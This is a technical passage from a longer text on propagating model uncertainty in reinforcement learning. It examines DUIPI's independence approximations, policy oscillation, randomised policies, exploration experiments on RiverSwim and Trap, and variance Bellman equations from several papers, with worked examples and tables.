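Hans and Udluft point out that this does not happen in DUIPI, which ignores the covariance between a Q-value and the rewards it depends on. In the slot machine example, DUIPI gives both machines a standard deviation of 0.23, whichever one is in use. That is far too low, but because the two values are equal, the policy does not switch.

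DUIPI does oscillate in another way, which Hans and Udluft describe for two actions with similar Q-values but different uncertainties. The less uncertain action can look better as a single deviation from the current policy, but be worse once the policy adopts it permanently.

Someone is selling a car. Each day one of four equally likely dealers phones, and the seller either accepts that dealer's price or waits for the next day's call. The estimated price is 10 for every dealer, with a standard deviation of 2, and the errors in the four estimates are independent. The discount factor is 0.9 and ξ is 1. Selling today depends on one estimate, so its lower value is 10 − 2 = 8. Waiting a day and then selling depends on the average of four estimates, which halves the standard deviation to 1. Discounting then gives a value of 9 and a standard deviation of 0.9.

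| Policy in the last sweep | Q-value of waiting | Standard deviation | Lower value of waiting | Lower value of selling | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sell | 9.0 | 0.900 | 8.10 | 8.00 | wait |
| wait | 8.1 | 0.405 | 7.70 | 8.00 | sell |
| sell | 9.0 | 0.900 | 8.10 | 8.00 | wait |

While the policy is to sell, waiting looks better because the cost of delay counts only once. When the policy changes to waiting, the next sweep counts the delay twice and selling looks better again, so the table cycles forever. Neither deterministic policy is stable, because "wait today, sell tomorrow" has the best lower value every day, and a seller who acts on it every day never sells the car.

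### Moving the policy in shrinking steps

To stop the switching, Schneegass and colleagues let the policy assign probabilities to actions and move it only part of the way in each sweep. Let *a*\* be the action with the highest lower value in state *s*. Sweep *m* then changes the probabilities to

$$\pi^m(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\min\bigl(\pi^{m-1}(a\mid s)+\tfrac1m,\,1\bigr)&a=a^*\\[6pt]\dfrac{\max\bigl(1-\pi^{m-1}(a^*\mid s)-\tfrac1m,\,0\bigr)}{1-\pi^{m-1}(a^*\mid s)}\,\pi^{m-1}(a\mid s)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

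In sweep *m*, the favoured action's probability rises by 1/*m*, and the others shrink in proportion so that the total stays at 1. For example, if three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first is the favoured action in sweep 10, the probabilities become 0.7, 0.225 and 0.075.

The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all actions, but its first step has size 1 and moves all the probability onto a single action. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses the same update but starts from the behaviour policy. Because the first step has size 1, the starting policy affects the result mainly through the Q-values and variances computed before that step.

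Hans and Udluft write that the shrinking steps ensure convergence and keep every possible policy reachable. The step sizes sum to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so the planner can still reach any policy, however late it changes direction. The smaller steps also end complete switches from one action to another, since after a thousand sweeps no probability can change by more than 0.001 in one sweep.

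This does not prove convergence, because steps of size 1/*m* can still add up to a slow drift that never stops. Ruling out this drift would require an argument about how the Q-values and variances respond to the policy, and the published convergence theorem does not provide one.

A policy that has settled is also not necessarily the best one. In the car example, DUIPI with this update settles where selling and waiting have equal lower values, at a 71 per cent chance of accepting each call. When the variance is calculated exactly, this policy's lower value is 8.05, compared with 8.00 for always selling and 8.06 for accepting 80 per cent of calls. Full-covariance propagation also misses the 80 per cent policy and settles at 89 per cent. The loss is tiny here, and it arises because the update equalises the lower values of the individual actions, whereas the seller cares about the lower value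 of the mixture.

Scholl and colleagues found that DUIPI sometimes chose actions that never occurred in the log, a problem that changing the step size cannot fix. The Dirichlet prior supplies transition probabilities even for a state-action pair without any data, so such an action gets a finite lower value and can still be chosen. Scholl and colleagues set the probability of these actions to zero wherever the state offered an alternative, and report that this strongly improved performance.

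### Randomising against a wrong model

Randomising the policy helps the iteration settle, but Schneegass and colleagues argue that it also spreads risk when the model is uncertain. An agent that always takes the same action relies entirely on one set of estimates, so mixing actions protects it much as buying several shares protects an investor. In a known MDP, an agent gains nothing by mixing actions, because some deterministic policy is always optimal.

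In the slot machine example, always playing one machine has a value of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Choosing a machine at random for each play still has a value of 10, but the errors in the two payout estimates partly cancel, so the standard deviation falls to 0.71. With ξ = 1, the lower value rises from 9.00 to 9.29. The standard deviation here measures uncertainty about the payout estimates, not luck on individual plays, so choosing at random reduces the risk of committing to a machine whose payout the log overstates. The reduction is smaller if the two estimates tend to err in the same direction.

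In their 2010 chapter, Schneegass and colleagues computed certain-optimal policies for a problem with two states, two actions in each, and a log of ten steps. The table gives the probabilities of the two actions in each state and the estimated lower value. The last column shows the lower value that the policy for ξ = 0 would have at each row's ξ. It uses a standard deviation of 0.34 for that policy, which follows from the published values at ξ = 0, −1 and −2, where the policy is the same.

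| ξ | State 1 | State 2 | Lower value | Lower value of the ξ = 0 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.52 / 0.48 | −0.66 | −0.94 |
| 2 | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.60 / 0.40 | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0.61 / 0.39 | 0.78 / 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 1 / 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| −3 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1.43 | 1.44 |

As ξ rises, the policy begins to mix actions in state 1 and then in state 2, and at ξ = 4 it chooses each action with nearly equal probability in both. Mixing gains only about 0.03 at ξ = 1, but 0.28 at ξ = 4. In the bottom row, the iteration seems to have settled on the wrong policy, since it switched actions in state 1 although the old policy would have scored slightly higher.

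To check these estimates, Schneegass and colleagues drew models from the prior, weighted each by how well it fit the logged data, and ran the policies on them. As expected, the most random policy had the highest 10th-percentile performance. The highest 90th-percentile performance came from a deterministic policy, though not the one with the best average. The estimated lower values were also close to the sampled percentiles. The test was favourable because the planner used the same prior from which the models were drawn. The randomised policies also beat the deterministic ones in every setting of Hans and Udluft's Wet-Chicken experiments, where the prior had not been deliberately matched in this way.

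Mixing actions lowers DUIPI's uncertainty estimate only if the variance of a state's value uses squared action probabilities. The equations in the 2010 chapter and in Hans's thesis include the square, but the pseudocode in both omits it. Without the square, playing the two slot machines equally often leaves the standard deviation unchanged at 0.23. With it, the standard deviation falls to 0.09, which overstates the benefit of mixing because the two Q-values share the same later errors.

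### Seeking uncertainty with a negative weight

If ξ is negative, the planner adds uncertainty to the Q-value, which suits an agent that can still experiment. Schneegass and colleagues also suggest a negative ξ for competitions where a contestant needs an exceptional result to win. Mixing has no advantage in these cases because it would reduce the uncertainty that a negative ξ favors, and the policies in the table are deterministic for every ξ of zero or below. An agent can explore with a negative ξ, then use the same program and the collected data to compute a cautious policy with a positive ξ.

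Exploration also needs the joint iteration. If the planner adds the uncertainty only after planning, the agent will try an unfamiliar action in its current state but will not plan a route to an unfamiliar region several steps away.

### Subtracting the uncertainty inside the Q-values

For exploration, Hans and Udluft introduced a variant in 2010, DUIPI with Q-modification (DUIPI-QM), which drops the separation between values and uncertainties. After each sweep it overwrites the Q-values with the lower values,

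$$Q^{m+1}(s,a)\leftarrow Q^{m+1}(s,a)-\xi\,\sigma Q^{m+1}(s,a)$$

and then chooses actions by the new numbers. The next sweep starts from these modified values, so the Bellman update itself carries the bonus or penalty back to earlier states. This helps when errors in different Q-values are strongly correlated and DUIPI's variances are too small, and it made DUIPI-QM a much better explorer than DUIPI on RiverSwim.

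The drawback is that the result is no longer the Q-function of any policy. Take a single slot machine with a payout of 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. With ξ = 1, DUIPI computes a value of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.23, and subtracting one from the other gives 9.77. DUIPI-QM converges to 7.71 because it subtracts 0.23 in every sweep, even though 0.23 already covers the uncertainty of the entire future. The discounted total of these subtractions is 2.29. The user can't read either the expected return or the confidence limit Q − ξσ from 7.71.

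With a negative ξ, the modified values can also grow without bound. A bonus raises the Q-values, which increases the effect of errors in the transition probabilities, and the resulting larger standard deviation raises the next bonus. Hans and Udluft prevented this by requiring ξ + γ < 1, which only makes sense for exploration if ξ stands for the weight's absolute value. With γ = 0.95, they used ξ = −0.049, just inside that limit, whereas DUIPI worked best on RiverSwim with ξ = −2. They left open whether DUIPI-QM would also work with a positive ξ to produce cautious policies.

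## The independence approximations and the errors they cause

DUIPI's variance update is correct only if the errors in all the inputs to a Bellman update are independent, but in practice they are correlated. DUIPI leaves out covariances between the transition probabilities of one action, between the values of different next states, between an estimate and the later values computed from it, and between the values of the actions available in one state. Each omission distorts the standard deviation differently. The worked examples below apply the published formulas to small cases and don't come from the papers.

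### Probabilities that must sum to one

Suppose an action leads to one of two states, and the Dirichlet counts, including imaginary observations, are 3 and 1. The estimated probabilities are then 0.75 and 0.25, each with a variance of 0.75 × 0.25/5 = 0.0375, and their covariance is −0.0375. Suppose also that the transitions give no reward and that the discounted values of the next states are known exactly to be 9 and 0. The true variance of the Q-value is (9 − 0)² × 0.0375 = 3.04. DUIPI computes 9² × 0.0375 + 0² × 0.0375, which gives the same variance and a standard deviation of 1.74.

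If both next values rise by 9, to 18 and 9, the gap between them is still 9. An error in the probabilities therefore changes the expected value by as much as before, and the true standard deviation stays at 1.74. But DUIPI squares the two values separately and gets a variance of (18² + 9²) × 0.0375 = 15.19, or a standard deviation of 3.90.

Write *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the two outcomes, each a reward plus a discounted next value, and *v* for the variance of either probability. The true variance is (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²*v* and DUIPI's is (*x*₁² + *x*₂²)*v*, so DUIPI is off by 2*x*₁*x*₂*v*. It overstates the uncertainty when the outcomes share a sign and understates it when they don't. With outcomes of 4.5 and −4.5, for instance, it gives 1.23 instead of 1.74. For any number of next states, with Dirichlet counts that total *N*, the excess variance is

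$$\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i\neq j}\hat P_i\,\hat P_j\,x_i\,x_j$$

This makes DUIPI's output depend on where the user sets the zero point of the rewards. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward raises the value of every policy by the same amount, so it should change no decision. With γ = 0.95, an extra 0.45 per step adds the 9 in the example. Suppose the agent also has an alternative known to be worth 4. With ξ = 1, the uncertain action scores 6.75 − 1.74 = 5.01, so DUIPI chooses it. After the shift, the alternative is worth 13 and the uncertain action scores 15.75 − 3.90 = 11.85, so DUIPI chooses the alternative. With the true standard deviation, the uncertain action would score 14.01 and still be chosen.

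In the extreme case, all the next states have the same value *c*, so errors in the probabilities have no effect and the true standard deviation is zero. DUIPI still computes a nonzero standard deviation, roughly proportional to *c*/√*N* when the outcomes are spread over many states. This penalizes actions for having few observations, by an amount that scales with the general level of the values. In Wet-Chicken, where no reward is negative, DUIPI therefore penalizes rarely tried actions more than their uncertainty justifies. This may help in Wet-Chicken, since the rarely visited states near the waterfall are the dangerous ones, but the benefit depends on how the benchmark happens to count rewards.

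### Next states that share a future

Suppose an action leads to one of *n* equally likely states, and all of them lead to a single state whose value has variance σ². We know every probability, and there are no rewards or discounting on the way. The agent always ends up in that last state, so the action's value also has variance σ². DUIPI adds *n* terms of (1/*n*)²σ² and gets σ²/*n*, because it treats *n* copies of one estimate as separate estimates whose errors partly cancel.

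With four next states, DUIPI's standard deviation is half the true value. The error compounds if the paths branch repeatedly. If the agent passes through three layers of four states, moving to a random state of the next layer each time, DUIPI divides the variance by 4 three times, so its standard deviation is an eighth of the true value.

The division by *n* in this example comes from the squared probability that multiplies each next-state variance. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2017) weights each variance by the probability itself, which removes the division.

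### A state that comes round again

In a system with one state and one action that runs forever, the same reward error recurs at every step. If the uncertain reward has standard deviation σ_R and γ = 0.95, the value's standard deviation is therefore σ_R/(1 − γ) = 20σ_R. DUIPI instead treats the errors at different steps as independent. Its recursion converges to σ² = γ²σ² + σ_R², which gives σ = σ_R/√(1 − γ²), or about 3.2σ_R.

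This underestimate of the standard deviation invalidates the confidence statement. If the error is normally distributed, a limit two standard deviations below the estimate should lie below the true value with a probability of 97.7 per cent. But two of DUIPI's standard deviations equal only 0.32 true standard deviations, so the probability is about 63 per cent. To restore it to 97.7 per cent, the user would need ξ = 12.5 instead of 2.

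| Discount factor | True σ, in units of σ_R | DUIPI's σ | Real coverage of the 97.7% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.15 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.29 | 68% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.20 | 63% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.09 | 56% |

The error shrinks when the agent takes longer to return to a state, because by then discounting has reduced the weight of that state's reward estimate. If the agent cycles through *L* states, each with its own independent and equally uncertain reward, DUIPI's standard deviation is too small by a factor of √((1 + γ^L)/(1 − γ^L)). For γ = 0.95, this factor is 6.2 with one state and 1.5 with twenty.

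Uncertain transition probabilities cause the same problem, because the value of the next state depends on the probabilities that lead to it. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, state that these probabilities and the next state's value are independent if the estimates for different state-action pairs err independently and no state recurs within an episode. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that one can remove the loops from any problem of fixed length by giving each time step its own copy of every state. But if the dynamics don't change over time, all the copies of a state share one set of true probabilities and rewards. Treating the copies' errors as independent again gives the looping state a standard deviation of 3.2.

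*Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) tests how much the independence assumption matters in less artificial systems. Its algorithm estimates the quantiles of a value's distribution and also assumes that transition probabilities and next-state values are independent. In a small MDP where the covariance between the two can be raised from zero, the estimated quantiles were accurate at zero and the error grew steadily with the covariance, though the paper describes it as relatively small. In a grid of three connected five-by-five rooms, where the agent can return to squares it has left, the bias was close to zero around the median and largest at the extreme quantiles. A cautious planner uses the low quantiles, so the estimates it relies on can be biased even when those near the median are accurate.

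### Randomising among correlated actions

DUIPI squares the policy's action probabilities, which is correct only if the errors in different actions' Q-values are independent. For two actions with equal standard deviations σ and a correlation of ρ, the true variance of an even mixture is σ²(1 + ρ)/2, but DUIPI sets ρ to zero.

Suppose two corridors lead to the same hall, one through a single exit and the other through four. The hall has an estimated value of 10, with a standard deviation of 4. Choosing an exit at random doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the hall's value, but if the policy uses the four exits equally, DUIPI gives the second corridor a standard deviation of 2. With ξ = 1, the planner would give up as much as 2 in reward to take that corridor.

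In the example with two slot machines, mixing them lowers the true standard deviation by 29 per cent, but it lowers DUIPI's estimate by 60 per cent. DUIPI also gets the source of the reduction wrong. Under the mixed policy, the two Q-values have a correlation of 0.98, so averaging them barely reduces the uncertainty. The true reduction comes from each machine's error counting half as often over the long run, which DUIPI does not track.

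The published pseudocode drops the square, which amounts to setting ρ to 1. This is right for the corridors and nearly right for the averaging step with the slot machines, but it ignores how mixing actions reduces uncertainty when their risks are separate.

### Two exploration experiments

A 2010 test by Hans and Udluft shows how dropping the covariances can affect an agent's behaviour. On two standard exploration problems, they ran full-covariance propagation, DUIPI, and DUIPI-QM, the variant that writes the weighted uncertainty into the Q-values. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, with γ = 0.95 and a negative caution weight.

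RiverSwim is a row of six states, numbered 0 to 5 from left to right, with a current flowing left. Swimming left always works, and it earns 5 in state 0. Swimming right from one of the middle states moves the agent forward with a probability of 0.3, leaves it in place with 0.6 and carries it back with 0.1. In state 5, swimming right earns 10,000 with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise takes the agent back to state 4. Given these probabilities, an agent that always swims right earns about 3.3 million in 5,000 steps, and one that stays in state 0 by swimming left earns 25,000.

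Trap is a maze with 18 states and four directions of movement. The agent earns 1 for each flag it carries to the goal and loses 10 whenever it enters the trap. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and sideways otherwise.

Hans and Udluft also ran two established methods. R-Max assigns the highest possible value to any action tried fewer than a set number of times. MBIE-EB adds a bonus to the Bellman update, and this bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries. The table shows the average total reward of each method at its best settings.

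| Method | RiverSwim, millions | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| DUIPI | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 554 ± 10 |
| Full covariance | 2.59 ± 0.08 | 521 ± 20 |
| DUIPI-QM | 3.16 ± 0.03 | 565 ± 11 |
| R-Max | 3.02 ± 0.03 | 469 ± 3 |
| MBIE-EB | 3.13 ± 0.03 | 558 ± 3 |

DUIPI earned less than a quarter as much as the full method on RiverSwim. Hans and Udluft explain that correlations are large between state-action pairs that are likely to lead to the same next state, and such pairs are common in RiverSwim. DUIPI ignores these correlations and underestimates the uncertainty, so the large uncertainty at the right bank doesn't reach the states further left. If the agent hasn't found the large reward after a few tries, it settles for the small one.

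We can use the published probabilities to calculate how severe this is. Suppose the policy always swims right and we know all the transition probabilities. The only uncertain quantity is the expected reward for swimming right in state 5, which has a standard deviation of 1.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True σ of the value | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
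| DUIPI's σ | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 1.07 |
| True σ divided by DUIPI's | 340 | 150 | 66 | 28 | 12 | 5 |

DUIPI's standard deviation is too low by a factor of 5 at the right bank and about 340 at the left. If the standard deviation of that expected reward were 1,000, DUIPI's bonus for setting out from state 0 would be about 12 even with ξ = −2, compared with a value of 100 for staying at the left bank. The true standard deviation would give a bonus of about 2,000 with ξ = −1.

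The calculation also suggests why DUIPI-QM did so well. Its bonus is multiplied by probabilities rather than their squares as it propagates left. A value from state 5 therefore keeps 37 per cent of its size in state 0, whereas DUIPI's standard deviation keeps 0.6 per cent. R-Max and MBIE-EB, which also include their optimism in the Q-values, found the right bank too.

A larger weight can't make up for this shortfall, because its size differs from state to state. DUIPI's best weight was twice that of the full method on both problems (−2 against −1 on RiverSwim and −0.1 against −0.05 on Trap), as one would expect if its standard deviations were too small. But a weight large enough for the far end of the river would be much too large near the uncertain state. In example runs on Trap, too much weight prolonged exploration. DUIPI stopped exploring the trap within 300 steps with ξ = −0.1, but was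 still exploring it after 1,000 steps with ξ = −1.

The three propagation methods earned similar amounts on Trap, which Hans and Udluft attribute to weaker correlations. Trap's moves are also more reliable, which reduces the error from assuming independence. If all the next states are equally uncertain and perfectly correlated, the fraction of the standard deviation that a DUIPI update retains is the square root of the sum of the squared transition probabilities. This fraction is 90 per cent for a move in Trap, but only 68 per cent for a stroke to the right in the middle of the river.

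These results measure earnings, which also depend on luck, the choice of weight and how much exploration the problem rewards, so they don't rank the methods by the accuracy of their standard deviations. On Trap, the full method trails each variant by no more than two standard errors, and its average comes from 50 runs instead of 1,000. On RiverSwim, it earned clearly less than DUIPI-QM, even though it tracks uncertainty more carefully. Hans and Udluft attribute this to peculiarities of the test problems and still expect the full method to be the best in general, but they offer no experiment that shows it.

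Some exploration methods would fail even with perfect variances. One popular approach draws a random Q-value for every state-action pair and, for one episode, takes the action with the highest value in each state. Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) proved in *Successor Uncertainties* that if the draws are independent and, in each state, symmetric around one common value, the agent follows any particular sequence of *L* actions with probability at most 2^−L, whatever the variances. For twenty actions, that is about one in a million per episode. The result doesn't apply directly to DUIPI, which doesn't draw Q-values at random, but it rules out using DUIPI's variances in this way on problems that require a long run of correct moves.

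RiverSwim shows that a cautious planner may barely lower the score of an action that leads towards a risk several steps away. The harm is limited if the agent can still turn back, because DUIPI assesses the risk more accurately once the agent is next to it, but greater if the early action commits the agent to the risk.

### Are the correlations usually small?

When Hans and Udluft introduced DUIPI, they defended the approximation by arguing that the correlations "in fact are small for many RL problems", because on average two state-action pairs have little chance of reaching the same next state. Schneegass and colleagues repeated the argument in 2010, alongside the RiverSwim results.

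It holds for some problems, but a shared next state isn't the only source of correlation. Swimming right from state 0 leads to state 0 or 1, and from state 5 to state 4 or 5. These pairs share no next state, but their values are perfectly correlated in the calculation above because both depend on the same unknown reward. The looping state has only one state-action pair, so it can't share a next state with another pair, and DUIPI is still wrong by a factor of 6. Two values are correlated if their discounted futures depend on the same uncertain estimates. With a discount factor close to 1, this is true of most states in a system that keeps returning to the same places.

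Scholl and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to size. The correlations mattered with 6 states and 2 actions but not with 18 states and 4 actions, so they used DUIPI for their own, larger benchmarks. But two problems that differ in so many other ways can't establish a trend with size. A longer RiverSwim would make DUIPI worse, because each additional middle state multiplies the discrepancy at the left bank by about 2.3. Greater size does help when it makes the agent take longer to return to the same estimates, as in the loop of twenty states. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* also assumes that the covariance between state-action pairs is negligible.

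### Why the total can err either way

With the usual estimators, three of the four omissions can only make the standard deviation too small. These are the omissions of covariances between next states, between repeat visits and between actions. Counting and the Dirichlet prior both treat the estimates for different state-action pairs as independent. In the closed form of the full method, the error in a value is then a sum of independent one-step errors, each multiplied by the discounted number of times that step occurs. This number is never negative, so a one-step error that raises one value cannot lower another. To first order, therefore, no two values have a negative covariance, and neither do a one-step error and a value that reuses it.

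The exception is the covariance between the probabilities of a single action, which can raise or lower the result. To show how it interacts with the rest, the table restores the missing covariances step by step for the pump from the earlier example. The pump has only one action, so it has no covariances between actions.

| Covariances included | σ, running | σ, stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None (DUIPI) | 1.46 | 0.73 |
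| Between the probabilities of one action | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Also between next-state values | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Also between estimates and the values that reuse them (full covariance) | 3.20 | 2.06 |

Including the covariances between the probabilities is easy, since they follow directly from the counts and add almost no computation. But making only this correction lowers the running pump's standard deviation from 1.46 to 0.86, further from the full method's 3.20. DUIPI's overstated one-step errors had partly offset the uncertainty it misses from repeat visits, which accounts for most of the gap here.

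DUIPI can also overestimate the standard deviation. Suppose the owner of the pump receives an extra payment of 1 for every hour, whether the pump runs or not. The log contains the same fifteen steps and the payment is certain, so the full method still gives 3.20. But all the values rise by 10, which raises DUIPI's standard deviation for the running pump from 1.46 to 5.49. An hourly charge of 0.3 instead would lower it to 0.62, and a payment of about 0.44 would make it match the full method by coincidence. The user therefore can't assume that DUIPI's standard deviation is a safe overestimate, or correct it with a fixed factor, because the net error depends on how far the values are from zero and how much of the future they share.

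## Bellman equations for the variance of a value

DUIPI is inaccurate because it drops covariances, and full-covariance propagation is too slow for large problems. Other researchers have found equations for a value's uncertainty that keep different covariances. Several of these equations rely on an assumption that many control problems violate. All of them evaluate a fixed policy, so a cautious planner has to recompute the variance whenever the policy changes.

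### Bias and variance from a small log

The earliest of these methods, from *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004), predates the Siemens work. It starts from the closed formula for a fixed policy's values, V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where R lists the expected reward in each state. Errors in the rewards average out because V is linear in R, but errors in the transition probabilities don't, because the inverse makes V nonlinear in P. A model that is right on average can therefore give values that are wrong on average, even if nobody uses it to pick the action with the highest estimated value.

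Suppose we know everything about the pump from the earlier example except its chance of staying on, which is really 0.8. If we estimate that chance from a log of five hours that each began with the pump running, we get one of these values.

| Hours in which the pump stayed on | Probability of such a log | Estimated value, pump running |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 10.00 |
| 4 | 41% | 4.11 |
| 3 | 20% | 2.07 |
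| 2 or fewer | 6% | 1.04 or less |

The estimated chance averages 0.8, but the estimated value averages 5.44, compared with a true value of 4.11. In a third of all logs the pump never stops, so the estimated value is 10. These overestimates outweigh the underestimates from other logs.

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, approximated both effects by expanding the closed formula to second order in the errors. Let X(s,i) be the discounted number of visits to state *i* when starting from *s*, which is what the inverse matrix contains. For a policy that takes one action per state, their matrix expressions reduce to

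$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\hat V(s)\bigr)\approx\sum_i X(s,i)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{s'}\bigl(R(i,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr)+v_R(i)}{n_i}$$

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\hat V(s)\bigr]-V(s)\approx\gamma\sum_i X(s,i)\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{s'}\bigl(R(i,s')+\gamma V(s'),\,X(s',i)\bigr)}{n_i}$$

Here *s′* is a random next state of *i*, *n*ᵢ is the number of observations of *i*, and *v*_R(*i*) is the average variance of a single reward. The variance formula has the same form as the limit of full-covariance propagation. It squares the total number of visits, so an error contributes in full each time the state recurs.

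The bias depends on whether the next states that are worth more also lead back to *i*. They do for the running pump. An hour that ends with the pump still on is worth 4.70, including its reward, and is followed by 5.14 discounted running hours. An hour that ends with the pump stopped is worth 1.75 and is followed by 2.43 discounted running hours. With five observations, the formula gives a bias of 1.18 and a standard deviation of 2.71, whereas the true figures are 1.33 and 3.32. With 500 observations, the formula gives 0.012 and 0.27, because the bias is inversely proportional to the number of observations and the standard deviation is inversely proportional to its square root. If no state recurs, X(*s′*,*i*) is zero for every next state and the bias disappears.

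It isn't obvious whether to raise or lower an estimate to correct for this bias. The frequentist calculation describes how estimates scatter around the truth. They are too high on average here, so it would subtract the bias. The Bayesian calculation in the 2004 paper describes how the plausible truths scatter around the estimate. It adds a term of the same form, because the average value over plausible pumps is higher than the value of the average pump. Mannor and colleagues concluded that correcting the bias isn't useful, since the standard deviation is usually much larger. With five observations, though, the bias is 40 per cent of the standard deviation.

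The expansion also assumes that model errors are small. The 2004 paper justifies dropping the higher-order terms if the error in the transition matrix, measured by a matrix norm, is less than (1 − γ)/γ. This limit is 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99, so longer horizons require far more accurate models.

### The mail-order catalogue test

Mannor and colleagues tested the formulas on records from a company that sold women's clothing by catalogue. Every two to three weeks, the company decided which customers would get the next catalogue. The data covered 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations, each for one customer in one mailing period. The model had 64 states, which combined four levels each of the time since a customer's last purchase, the number of items bought, and their average price. The reward was the profit after mailing costs.

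They treated the model estimated from all the data as the truth and split the data at random into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations. In that model, with a discount factor of 0.98 per mailing, the company's existing policy was worth $28.54 per customer, averaged equally over the states. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, and 95 per cent of them lay between $26.59 and $30.49. Their standard deviation was $0.97, so even an estimate from more than half a million observations could easily be off by a dollar.

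The next test checked whether the formula could predict this spread from a single part of the data. If it can, and the errors are normally distributed, about 68 per cent of estimates should lie within one predicted standard deviation of the truth and 95 per cent within two. The bias and standard deviation in the table come from larger parts of about 1.6 million observations.

| Discount factor | Bias, % of value | Standard deviation, % of value | Within one predicted σ | Within two |
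|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 3.57 | 67.7% | 95.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 3.26 | 67.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.98 | 0.42 | 3.33 | 68.8% | 95.5% |
| 0.996 | 2.38 | 5.26 | 63.0% | 92.2% |

The predictions are accurate up to a discount factor of 0.98 and slightly too confident at 0.996, where the terms the expansion omits matter more. The test was favourable because each part held an average of about 1,400 observations for every transition that occurred, whereas a cautious planner mostly needs variances for actions with only a handful of observations.

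The formulas are also invalid when the planner uses the same data to choose the policy. When Mannor and colleagues optimised the mailing policy on 1 per cent of the data, the planned value was too high by an average of 6.3 per cent of the true optimum of $33.59. That is about twice the standard deviation for a fixed policy. They suggest planning on one part of the data and evaluating the policy on another, which removes this bias but leaves less data for planning.

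### Weighting by the probability instead of its square

O'Donoghue and colleagues replaced the matrix inverse with a recursion that, like DUIPI, needs only one variance per state-action pair. Their uncertainty Bellman equation, written here with a discount factor, is

$$u(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\gamma^2\sum_{s',a'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,u(s',a')$$

where ν is the local uncertainty. DUIPI multiplies the variance of each next value by the squares of P̂ and π, whereas this equation uses P̂ and π themselves. O'Donoghue and colleagues justify this with Jensen's inequality, by which the square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares. If two equally likely next values are off by 3 and −1, for example, the average error is 1 and its square is 1, while the squared errors average 5. The inequality holds however the errors are related.

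For the earlier action with four equally likely next states, the uncertainty Bellman equation therefore passes on the full σ² instead of DUIPI's σ²/4. This is correct if the four errors are identical and too high otherwise. A planner using this equation may be too cautious, but it won't underestimate the risk when several paths lead to the same state.

The local uncertainty is a much looser bound:

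$$\nu(s,a)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(R(s,a)\bigr)+Q_{\max}^2\sum_{s'}\frac{\sigma^2_{\hat P}(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat P(s'\mid s,a)}$$

Q_max is the largest value that any state-action pair could have. An error in a transition probability therefore counts as if it applied to the highest possible value, even when all the next states have the same value. For the action with Dirichlet counts of 3 and 1 and next values of 9 and 0, the true variance was 3.04. With a Q_max of 10, this formula gives 20. O'Donoghue and colleagues call some of their bounds crude, and in their experiments they replace the constant with a tuned one.

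Zhou, Li and Wang tightened the equation in 2020 by using the actual next values. Their local term is the variance of Σ p(*s′*|*s*)V̄(*s′*) over the plausible models *p*, where V̄ is the value averaged over those models. This gives the correct 3.04 in the example because it includes the negative covariance between probabilities that sum to one.

### A recursion that equals the variance

*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) gives a local term that makes the solution equal to the posterior variance instead of an upper bound on it. Its proof expands second moments, but the law of total variance gives the same result in fewer steps. By this law, if we sort cases into groups, the total variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group averages.

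Draw a plausible model *p*, use it to draw a next state *s′*, and record the value of *s′* in that model, V_p(*s′*). We can group these cases by model or by next state, and both must give the same total:

$$\mathrm{Var}_p\Bigl(\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s)V_p(s')\Bigr)+\mathbb E_p\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim p}V_p(s')\bigr]=\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)\,U(s')+\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim\hat P}\bar V(s')$$

On the left, the cases are grouped by model. The first term is how much the expected next value differs between models. If the rewards are known, this is the variance we want, U(*s*), divided by γ². The second term is the average randomness of the next value within a single model. On the right, the cases are grouped by next state. U(*s′*) is the uncertainty about the value of each next state, and the last term is the spread of the average values between next states. Rearranging gives

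$$U(s)=\gamma^2u(s)+\gamma^2\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)\,U(s'),\qquad u(s)=\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim\hat P}\bar V(s')-\mathbb E_p\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim p}V_p(s')\bigr]$$

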